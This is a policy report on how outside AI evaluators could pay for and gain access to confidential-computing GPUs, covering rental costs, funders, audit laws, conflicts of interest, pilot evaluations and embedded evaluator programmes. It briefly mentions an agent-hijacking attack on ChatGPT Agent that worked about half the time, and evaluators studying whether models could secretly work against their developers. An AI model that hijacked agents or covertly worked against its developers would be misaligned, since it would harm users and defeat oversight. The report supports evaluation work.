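The type of research affects the cost far more than the price of a GPU-hour does. The figure for reading activations comes from Pour Demain's experiment, in which the copying tool made the processor send the GPU its instructions one at a time. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode on one B200, and the total rose to about 31 microseconds per instruction when eight worked together. In a simulated model, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the instructions were sent one at a time,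 but only 4% longer when the software recorded them all and sent them as one batch. A tool that copied activations without breaking up these batches could therefore save more money than any discount on the rental.

Untuned software is a smaller risk and easier to avoid. Asad and Grunseid report losses of 30% to 40% with standard serving software. Their result supports the view that software caused much of the similar loss Schambach and colleagues measured on an H200. A trial run with an open model would reveal the problem for less than $100 an hour.

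Delays cost money even when no GPU is running, because staff still have to be paid. Two extra months of negotiation would cost more than the whole month's GPU rental, including idle time. Short projects would therefore benefit more from a standard contract and software that developers have already approved than from cheaper GPUs. The rental price matters much more for a team that rents a node all year. Phala's reserved rate would save such a team about $260,000, enough to employ another researcher.

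## Who could pay for outside research capacity

The developers whose models are being tested are the most likely to pay for confidential GPUs. They already control many GPUs and can easily afford the cost, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. Developers also have the most to gain from a favourable report. Other funders have less at stake in the findings, but most cannot test a proprietary model without its developer's agreement.

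In October 2026, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* called the funding of evaluators an open question, although Anthropic, OpenAI and President Trump had all endorsed using them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Most evaluators are small nonprofits, for which a project costing about $113,000 for one week of GPU time, or $1.7 million for a year, is a large commitment.

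### Developers

Developers mostly support outside researchers with credits for their ordinary APIs. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic and Google run similar schemes. These credits don't pay for confidential GPUs, but $1,000 in cash would rent eight confidential B300s from Verda for about ten and a half hours.

Larger payments may follow. OpenAI wrote in an October post, quoted by CNBC, that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

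A developer could also lend some of its own machines. One eight-GPU server for a few weeks would be enough for many evaluations. The weights would stay in the developer's data centre, and its engineers would have less work adapting the model to unfamiliar hardware. The developer would lose the revenue the server would otherwise earn, which at Verda's prices is at most about $835,000 a year for eight B300s.

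Large frontier developers can afford the year-long project. Illinois counts a company as one only if it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The project would cost such a company at most 0.35% of that revenue, so persuading it to take part is harder than finding the money.

A developer that lends an evaluator a machine has a lot of control over the evaluation, because it chooses when the machine is free and has physical access to the hardware. An evaluator with secret tests would therefore do better with money to rent a machine elsewhere, if the developer is willing to send its encrypted weights there.

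### The conflict of interest

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. If a small nonprofit expects most of next year's income from one developer, it has a reason to choose easier tests or soften its conclusions, even if the developer never asks for a particular result.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, with more than 100 signatories. The document calls for outside evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Under the conditions, developers should not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them.

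The Forum does not rule out fixed payments from developers. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favorable result in the current evaluation, but the evaluator still has a reason to please the developer, who can hire someone else next time. Somebody other than the developer has to choose the evaluator to remove that incentive.

Several developers could pay into a pooled fund for outside research, with an independent board deciding who gets the money. Anthropic proposed something similar in its June 2026 policy framework, which is quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). It called for government funding or "pooled funding" so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer, and for money to help new organisations become evaluators.

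The details would determine how independent the fund is:

- Developers should commit their contributions several years ahead, so that none can withdraw after a critical report.
- Developers should have no vote on which evaluators receive money.
- Each contribution should come with a duty to provide access to the developer's models, because otherwise a developer could pay its share and still refuse an unwelcome evaluator.
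- The fund should be able to pay for machines outside the developers' own clouds.

The AI Safety Fund is a partial precedent. The Frontier Model Forum announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund pools money from competing companies, but it is not fully independent of them because the Forum is their industry body.

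Nuclear regulation is a stricter model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the proposed AI evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs those inspectors and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, so the plants bear most of the cost but cannot choose or dismiss the inspectors. An AI version would need a law, since no developer has to pay into a voluntary fund.

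Even in a well-designed pool, competing contributors share an interest in findings that don't lead to expensive new rules. Pooling therefore reduces any single company's influence more than it reduces the industry's.

### Governments

Governments already pay their own staff to evaluate AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models with developers' cooperation. The UK institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025 with about £15 million and up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Those credits could pay for machines with Amazon's own attestation, but not for NVIDIA's confidential mode, which Amazon does not offer.

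Researchers can often use public research computers free of charge instead of renting. But the following large European machines cannot protect a frontier-scale model, judging by their hardware and NVIDIA's published requirements.

| Computer | Main AI hardware | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | Grace Hopper | The Grace processor has neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV-SNP |
| JUPITER, Germany | Grace Hopper | The same |
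| MareNostrum 5, Spain | H100 with Intel processors | Four GPUs per server, while Protected PCIe needs eight |
| Leonardo, Italy | A100 | Older than the generations NVIDIA supports |
| LUMI, Finland | AMD GPUs | No documented confidential mode |

In its October 2026 announcement, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to racks that combine Grace CPUs with Blackwell GPUs, but did not mention Grace Hopper. Isambard-AI and JUPITER, which use Grace Hopper, may therefore never become suitable through a software update. The last four computers in the table belong to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. Isambard-AI is part of the UK AI Research Resource.

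The US National AI Research Resource is more flexible because it combines time on public machines with donations from companies. Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits to the resource's pilot in 2024. Azure rents out a confidential machine with one H100, so such credits could be useful for small models if their terms cover that machine, but they would not help with a model that needs eight GPUs.

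Developers might refuse to put their weights on a public supercomputer even if it had confidential-computing GPUs. Hundreds of research groups share these systems, and the operators are used to supporting open science rather than guarding secrets worth billions of dollars. Developers would probably be more willing to use a separate server run by a national security institute, though some would still distrust the government.

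The simplest contribution would be to buy one or two eight-GPU Blackwell servers with Intel or AMD processors and reserve them for evaluations. Governments could also require confidential mode in tenders for future research computers, which would cost far less than adding it later.

Government funding also puts pressure on researchers. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may keep findings secret for security reasons. It also has to stay on good terms with developers if it relies on their voluntary cooperation. According to CNBC, Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so a large US federal programme of adversarial testing is unlikely for now.

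### Foundations and private donors

Several foundations have budgets large enough to pay for confidential GPUs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced a $40 million call for technical AI safety research in early 2025. That year, Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects. Researchers can usually spend a cash grant with any cloud provider, so a foundation could fund confidential machines without a special programme. It would only have to accept a higher computing budget than most academic projects request.

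杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports a newer scheme in which SFC, a non-profit organisation, is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental bodies that organise safety inspections between rival AI developers. An independent supervisor would start and lead each inspection, and would hire a rival developer as a contractor to provide extra experts, computing power and AI systems. The developer under inspection would have to agree.

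Jaan Tallinn, an investor, is giving at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two that other donors give, up to another $5 million. If other donors give $10 million, the total will reach $20 million.

杨 does not mention confidential GPUs, but this arrangement could need them. If an inspection involved running one company's model on a competitor's computers, the model's owner would want strong proof that the competitor could not copy it. Confidential mode could provide some of that proof, but not all of it, because the competitor would have physical access to the machines. It would be safer to leave the model with its owner and use the competitor's computers only to analyse results.

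Foundation money is less closely tied to the developers, but critics question its independence too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety research. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew with the movement's funding. He points out that the head of one evaluator, Guidelight, has worked for both OpenAI and the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy.

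These connections make it more likely that evaluators share assumptions about which risks deserve attention and so neglect others, though they do not show that a donor changed any result. Donors can also have a financial interest in the outcome. Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. A rule that only bars evaluators and developers from owning stakes in each other would not cover donors' investments. Disclosing major donors' investments would help, as would money from foundations with different priorities.

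### Cloud and chip companies

Cloud companies support researchers mainly with credits, which cost them less than cash when machines would otherwise stand idle. A credit's usefulness for a confidential evaluation depends more on which machines the company rents out than on the credit's value. Even a very large credit at Google or Microsoft would not provide eight protected GPUs. Verda and Phala rent out suitable machines, but they are much smaller and have less to give away.

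Before accepting a credit, an evaluator should check whether it covers the confidential machine by name, whether the account will have enough quota, and whether the credit will expire before negotiations with the developer are likely to end.

Providers could help at little cost by changing their terms. A two-day test on eight of Phala's B300s costs about $49,000 because of its 30-day minimum. Two days at the same hourly rate would cost about $3,300. Waiving the minimum would cost Phala much less than the difference if it could rent the server to someone else for the other 28 days. Google could also help by giving evaluators access to a confidential Blackwell system like the one it runs for Apple.

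NVIDIA could lend servers to outside researchers or pay a provider to keep some of its servers in confidential mode. NVIDIA would benefit commercially, because a successful evaluation would advertise confidential computing to its main customers.

These companies are not neutral either, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If Google gives credits for a test of Gemini, the developer is funding a test of its own model. Credits also tie an evaluator to one provider's machines, which matters if the developer or the evaluator would prefer a host with no stake in the model.

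### What the audit laws pay for

New audit rules will bring money to outside assessors, mostly from developers. But little of it is likely to pay for GPUs, because most of the rules concern companies' procedures rather than how their models behave.

| Measure | Must developers have an outside assessment? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer may pay the auditor |
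| California SB 813 | No | The assessed company may pay at market rates |
| California AB 1405 | No, it regulates auditors | Auditors pay a registration fee |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | The developer hires the auditor |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only if the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | Probably the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Mainly the developer |
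| White House accord | No legal duty | Not specified, probably the developer |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which includes an audit duty, on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed a similar duty but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had strong influence.

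The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch auditors the next year.

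The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own published safety framework. Reading documents and interviewing staff may be enough for that. The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, but it does not specify whether these include a running model, and it does not provide for computing power. The developer can also insist that the auditor review confidential material on its premises, so the audit is less likely to use a rented machine elsewhere.

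The same law offers a less direct route to funding. Each framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. In its framework, a developer could promise third-party evaluations on confidential GPUs, and the auditor would then have to check that it kept the promise. Under the Act, giving a model to an outsider primarily for evaluation also does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger the reports that a public release requires.

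California passed two laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment from the companies they assess at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the results. They must also report changes in their funding that affect their independence. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says the law takes effect on 1 January and describes the framework as voluntary.

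No company has to hire an assessor, so how much companies spend depends on what they gain from it. Under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but also less reason to shop around for an easy certificate.

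The second law, AB 1405, requires California to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and charge auditors an annual fee (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). After that, unregistered auditors may not perform audits the law covers. SB 813 defines such audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an academic who studies a model's dangerous abilities would probably not need to register.

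AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version extended the ban to the 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could finish a favourable report and then start negotiating for a job.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee, the draft would require large developers to hire an assessor twice a year. A federal centre would license the assessors and also test models itself. Developers would again choose their assessors, but from a government-controlled list.

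**European Union.** Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, which could include an enclave. It can fine a developer that refuses access, which puts it in a stronger position than most evaluators. The Act, as passed in 2024, does not require developers to pay for these evaluations, so the money presumably comes from the EU budget.

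The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to making developers supply hardware. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models that could pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. They can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They also agree not to train on evaluators' questions without permission. Confidential GPUs would let evaluators verify that signatories keep this promise, but the code does not require them.

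Six companies signed the voluntary **White House accord** on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists an independent external auditor or evaluator as one of the accord's four layers of control. The auditor assesses whether the company's other controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company will presumably hire its own auditor and decide how much to spend.

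In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted by the California committee, California business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked the resources for complex audits. Mandatory audits could help build the field by creating steady demand. But if the only guaranteed income comes from checking paperwork, auditors will hire people for that and have little reason to learn how to test a model inside an enclave.

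### Renting, reserving or buying

The best use of the money depends mainly on how many days a year the GPUs are busy. The table compares ways of getting eight confidential B300s. The rental prices date from late November 2026. Buying is assumed to cost $500,000 for the server, plus $100,000 a year for hosting, power and maintenance over three years.

| Option | Cost | Cheaper than hourly rental above |
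|---|---|---|
| Verda, by the hour | $2,289 a day | |
| Phala, by the month | $49,000 for 30 days | 21 days a month |
| Phala, reserved for a year | $575,000 a year | 251 days a year |
| Buying | $267,000 a year | 117 days a year |

Hourly rental is best for a single project because the evaluator can stop paying when the work ends. Buying looks attractive for an organisation that would use the server for more than about four months a year. If the server cost $800,000, that threshold would rise to about 160 days a year.

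A serious drawback of buying is that the evaluator would have physical access to the machine, so the developer would have to trust the evaluator not to attack the hardware. Otherwise, a trusted host would have to house the server, which would add to the cost.

The buyer also risks the hardware becoming too small. Eight B300s cannot hold some of the largest open models today, even after compression, and newer models may be larger. With a long reservation, the risk is instead that rents fall. Someone who signed a multi-year contract in October 2026 would have paid more than customers who waited until rents fell in November.

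### One shared facility or many grants

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposes a central body that would accredit evaluators and distribute money to them. The proposal is a response to companies either evaluating their own systems or choosing the vendors who do. Such a body could also run a server for the evaluators it approves, or pay a provider to run one.

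Suppose that 20 groups each need eight B300s for two weeks a year. Renting separately from Verda would cost them about $641,000 in total. Sharing one server reserved from Phala for the whole year would cost $575,000, only about 10% less. The groups would use it for 280 days, leaving 85 for maintenance and changes between projects. On the assumptions above, a facility that bought the server could save more than half.

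Sharing the preparation could save more than sharing a reserved server. If 20 groups each spend $25,000 on legal and security review, the total cost is $500,000. A facility with a standard contract and software that developers had already approved might save $250,000 of that. It would also shorten the negotiations.

Grants are more flexible than a shared server, which can take only one large project at a time. Twenty groups with their own money can rent 20 servers in the same week, such as just after an important model is released. Each group can also choose a host accepted by the developer whose model it is studying. If every group relied on a single facility and a major developer refused to use it, none of them would have access to that developer's models.

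A funder with about $1 million a year could combine the two approaches. It could pay for the standard contract and software first, keep one server for regular work, and give the rest as small grants for renting extra machines at busy times. It would be sensible to rent by the hour in the first year and reserve or buy a server only after several developers have agreed to use it, because the GPUs would stand idle without their models.

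## How scarcity affects which evaluators get access

OpenMined has taken part in two trials in which an AI developer and an outside evaluator used a confidential GPU together. Each trial needed one H100, and neither team reports difficulty finding one. Larger models need eight or more GPUs, which few providers rent out in confidential mode, so a shortage could limit who gets to test them. There is some evidence for this, but more evidence that access depends on developers, who mostly choose organisations they already know.

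### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, OpenMined tried out the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how one test was run. Each of two organisations put its file on its own server, with a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using only the fakes, then submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Staff at both organisations read and signed the code. The servers then sent the real files over an encrypted channel to a confidential H100 on Azure, which ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut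 down.

This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Getting each organisation to approve its part in the pilot probably took far longer than the call. The teams planned to assess how long these approvals took but published no figure.

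In the pilot, the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real product. The teams also didn't settle how to split the cost of computing, and listed this as future work for larger tests.

### The Gemini evaluation

The second trial, which Isaac and colleagues announced on 27 August 2026, used real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

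Two evaluators tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, went first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

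The test ran in Confidential Space on a Google Cloud confidential A3 machine with one H100. Google sent in the uncompressed weights. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind did not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses, and neither evaluator saw the weights.

The main weaknesses were the Gemini code that AVERI could not inspect and Google's role in verifying the attestation. Trask and colleagues admit another weakness in their technical paper on the pilot. Outsiders can read the source code of Confidential Space's operating system but cannot rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys.

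Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the arrangement should work well against an accidental leak, such as test prompts ending up in a log that someone later uses for training. It offers less protection against a company that sets out to read the prompts. A host other than Google would reduce that risk.

The paper gives no cost or run time and doesn't say who paid for the machine. It says only that, in general, the party that launches the enclave pays for it. The slowdown it quotes, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. OpenMined says the foundation Coefficient Giving supported its work for several years, but that doesn't show who paid Google Cloud.

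The machine was probably a minor expense. At Azure's price of $6.98 an hour, an H100 costs about $1,200 a week, while this project involved staff from five organisations. Google also wanted the test to happen, so nobody had to persuade a cloud company to provide the machine. The pilot is therefore poor evidence of what an evaluator would face if it had to find its own GPUs.

### The case that scarcity selects evaluators

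The argument that scarcity favours certain evaluators has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Few providers rent out confidential machines large enough for a frontier-scale model | In November 2026, only Verda and Phala published terms for eight GPUs | Strong |
| Rental terms make short projects difficult | Phala has minimum terms, and Google has quotas and few zones, but Verda rents by the hour | Mixed |
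| Rich or well-connected groups cope better with these terms | A project with one week of GPU time costs about $113,000, but nobody has compared how different evaluators manage | Plausible |
| As a result, these groups test models and others don't | The evaluators in the pilots fit the pattern, but they had other advantages too | Weak |

The third step is plausible. A state institute can commit to a month's rental before it knows the exact test date, and a developer's partner may be able to borrow a machine, but a university group with a fixed grant can do neither.

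However, Pour Demain, a small Brussels think tank, has already run the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 on a large confidential machine with eight H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that their company, Tinfoil, was "eager to collaborate" once it learned of the project. Contact with a vendor that had a product to demonstrate did matter here, but a large budget apparently wasn't essential. Pour Demain also didn't need the developer's permission, because anyone can download GLM-5.1.

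The timing doesn't fit the fourth step, because state institutes had privileged access to models well before anyone ran a real evaluation on a confidential GPU. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before the launch. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff, and doesn't mention computing power.

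This evidence is incomplete because groups that look for GPUs and give up rarely publish a paper about it. Developers could help by reporting how many evaluators they approved for enclave work and how many of those could not find a machine. A few such cases would support the scarcity argument better than a list of products and prices.

### The developer's consent

Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. Their view supports this explanation less than it seems to, because they compare that work with the slowdown from encryption, not with the difficulty of finding a machine to rent. Their experience also comes from single-GPU tests.

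Better support comes from how developers treat outsiders when hardware isn't an obstacle. Developers already have the GPUs to give evaluators deeper access through their own systems, yet they seldom do. McCann-Sayles and Verma say the biggest reason is the risk of leaks. They sell a product that reduces this risk, so they have a financial interest in saying so, but Charnock and colleagues also name security as one of two main obstacles. The other is staff time, because the developer's employees have to set up the safeguards and support the evaluators.

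Evaluators also have little time before a release. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator given five days can't spend two months negotiating over enclave software, even if a machine is ready.

Some developers also worry about what evaluators will publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An enclave can't settle this kind of dispute, because a report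 on how a model behaves can embarrass its owner even if the weights stay secret.

Future security standards may rule out rented machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for defending the most important models against the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Any system with direct access to the weights would have to stay in an isolated zone within a single building, on a network with no outside connections. This includes systems for answering questions, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). A physical limit on outgoing data would make the weights hard to steal even if other defences failed.

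Ordinary cloud machines could not meet these rules, however cheap and plentiful they became. Thiergart and colleagues also find current chips inadequate. Blackwell, for example, relies on the CPU to isolate its memory. The document is a preliminary draft that no developer has to follow. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but their companies don't necessarily endorse it. Its rules would apply only to models that a developer considers dangerous or valuable enough, so older and smaller models could still go to outside machines.

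### If the GPUs were free

If every evaluator could use eight confidential B300s for free, the project budgeted earlier with a week of GPU time would cost about $93,000 instead of $113,000, and the one with a month would cost $252,000 instead of $339,000. The savings would matter to a small group, but each project would still need a developer's consent, a contract and software that both sides accept.

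Free GPUs would make little difference to most research on open models, because anyone can download those models and test them privately on hardware without confidential mode. Free GPUs would mainly help the few evaluators that already have a willing developer, and researchers who build tools for enclaves. The tool builders could be important in the long run, because a developer is more likely to approve software that has already worked on a large open model.

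At present, developers' consent seems to limit evaluators' access more than hardware scarcity does. If every developer agreed to send encrypted weights to any competent evaluator, scarcity would probably soon become the main limit. Evaluators would compete for the eight-GPU machines at Verda and Phala, and they would have nowhere to run models too large for one server.

The two limits also affect each other. A developer may refuse an evaluation because the only available machine belongs to a small company it has never worked with. In that case, a shortage of hosts the developer trusts looks like unwillingness. If Google or Microsoft rented out confidential machines with eight GPUs, a developer that already keeps its weights with that company might find it easier to agree.

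### Routes around the rental market

Most outside evaluators use the developer's own GPUs, so the supply of confidential machines doesn't affect them directly.

| Route | Who gets in | Whose secrets it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Almost anyone who accepts the terms | The developer's |
| Special access before release | State institutes and a few specialist groups | The developer's |
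| Embedded evaluators | METR, Accenture, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire so far | The developer's, through contracts and redactions |
| The developer's secure zone, as in the SL5 draft | People who pass the developer's vetting | The developer's |
| Enclave | AVERI and Singapore's institute so far, with a proprietary model | Both parties' |

**Interfaces.** The public interface is the most open route, but it allows only questions and answers. A few organisations get more access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with "deep, non-public access", including to versions of the models that don't refuse requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the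 problem within one business day. These results show that outsiders can find and test flaws on a developer's own machines when the developer cooperates.

**Embedded evaluators** work inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

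Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would exclude an evaluator with such ties. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

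By mid-October, Anthropic had admitted six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. They received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators:

- At the lowest tier, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
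- Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.
- At the top tier, METR has nearly the same access as staff. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months to study whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms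 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI will also give Apollo the computing power for its own tests. A group that wins one of these places gets access to unreleased models, training data and GPUs without renting anything, so the places are the scarce resource. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts them with the large, rotating teams of examiners in big banks.

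Places for embedded evaluators may stay scarce because developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule presumably applies to individuals, not whole organisations. Even so, METR would need separate teams, which is difficult for a small non-profit.

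Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

Embedding has a serious weakness for evaluators with secret tests, because their questions run on the developer's machines, where the developer could read them. An enclave can keep a benchmark secret from the developer, but it can't reveal how the developer trained the model, which embedded teams can find out. A developer that wanted thorough scrutiny would offer both embedding and enclave access.

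Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, anyone studying the weights of a protected model would have to work inside the developer's isolated zone. Unescorted entry would require the highest level of vetting, including interviews with the person and their references, and nobody could work there alone. Each piece of software would have to be tested and signed before it ran, so an academic with a new interpretability tool could wait a long time. The limit on outgoing data would also make it hard to take away large sets of activations. State institutes, whose staff may already hold security clearances, would be best placed to use this route.

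### Academics, smaller countries and replication

Academics have the most to gain from an open enclave system because they are the least likely to get an embedded place. They can study open models freely, but they can't easily check whether their findings hold for the proprietary models that most people use. An interpretability researcher might find a pattern linked to deception in an open model and have no way to look for it in Gemini or Claude. Credits for an ordinary interface don't help, since the interface doesn't show activations.

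Academic timetables make the problem worse. A grant may take a year to arrive and then cover only fixed dates, while developers release new models every few months and offer only short testing windows. A permanent organisation can keep people ready for these windows, but a doctoral student usually has to study whichever model is available.

Smaller countries have their own reasons to want access. Singapore's institute tested Gemini for harms specific to Singapore, which an American or British evaluator might not think to look for. Its part in the pilot shows that a small state can be among the first to use the technology, but Singapore has money and a well-established AI institute, and poorer countries would find it harder to do the same.

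Location could stop some evaluators even with a developer's support. Google lists zones for its confidential A3 only in Europe and the US, so if the pilot used one of them, Singapore's secret prompts left the country, though in encrypted form. A government that forbids this for sensitive data would need a machine at home or in a country it trusts, and very few hosts currently offer one that can run a frontier-scale model.

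Larger states have alternatives to confidential-computing GPUs. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technical checks such as enclaves. But a country needs bargaining power to send inspectors into a foreign company's data centre. Countries without that power depend more on technology that works remotely, so they lose more when it is scarce.

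Replication is difficult under every route. Charnock and colleagues say that independent replication needs stable access to the same model, even after the developer has replaced it. They warn that without such access, developers can disclose only their best results. On a public interface, the developer may update or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the test. Readers of an embedded team's report can't repeat its work, because the evidence stays inside the company.

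Enclaves could make replication much easier. The attestation records the fingerprints of the weights and the test code, so a second team could prove that it had tested the same model with the same code. The second team could also run the first team's secret questions without seeing them. A week on eight B300s costs about $16,000, and the second team could reuse software that the developer had already approved. But the developer would have to keep the old weights and agree to a second test, and it has little reason to do so if the first result was favorable.

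### Rules for sharing scarce machines

If a public body or a fund ran a few shared servers, it would have to decide who could use them. Scientific facilities have long faced this problem, and most combine several rules.

**Peer review** is the most common way to allocate scarce research equipment. Panels of astronomers rank proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope, which receives requests for several times more observing time than it has. Since 2018, Hubble's reviewers have judged proposals without seeing applicants' names, to reduce the advantage of famous applicants. Peer review would work less well for AI evaluation. The field has so few established groups that reviewers could often guess who wrote a proposal, and many reviewers would be competing for the same machines. They would also have to judge a test without reading its secret questions.

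Peer review is slow, too. A yearly competition can't help an evaluator who learns on Monday that a developer will open a model for testing on Thursday. Hubble partly solves this problem by letting its director assign up to 10% of the observing time directly, for example to study an unexpected event in the sky. A shared GPU facility could similarly reserve some time for pre-release tests.

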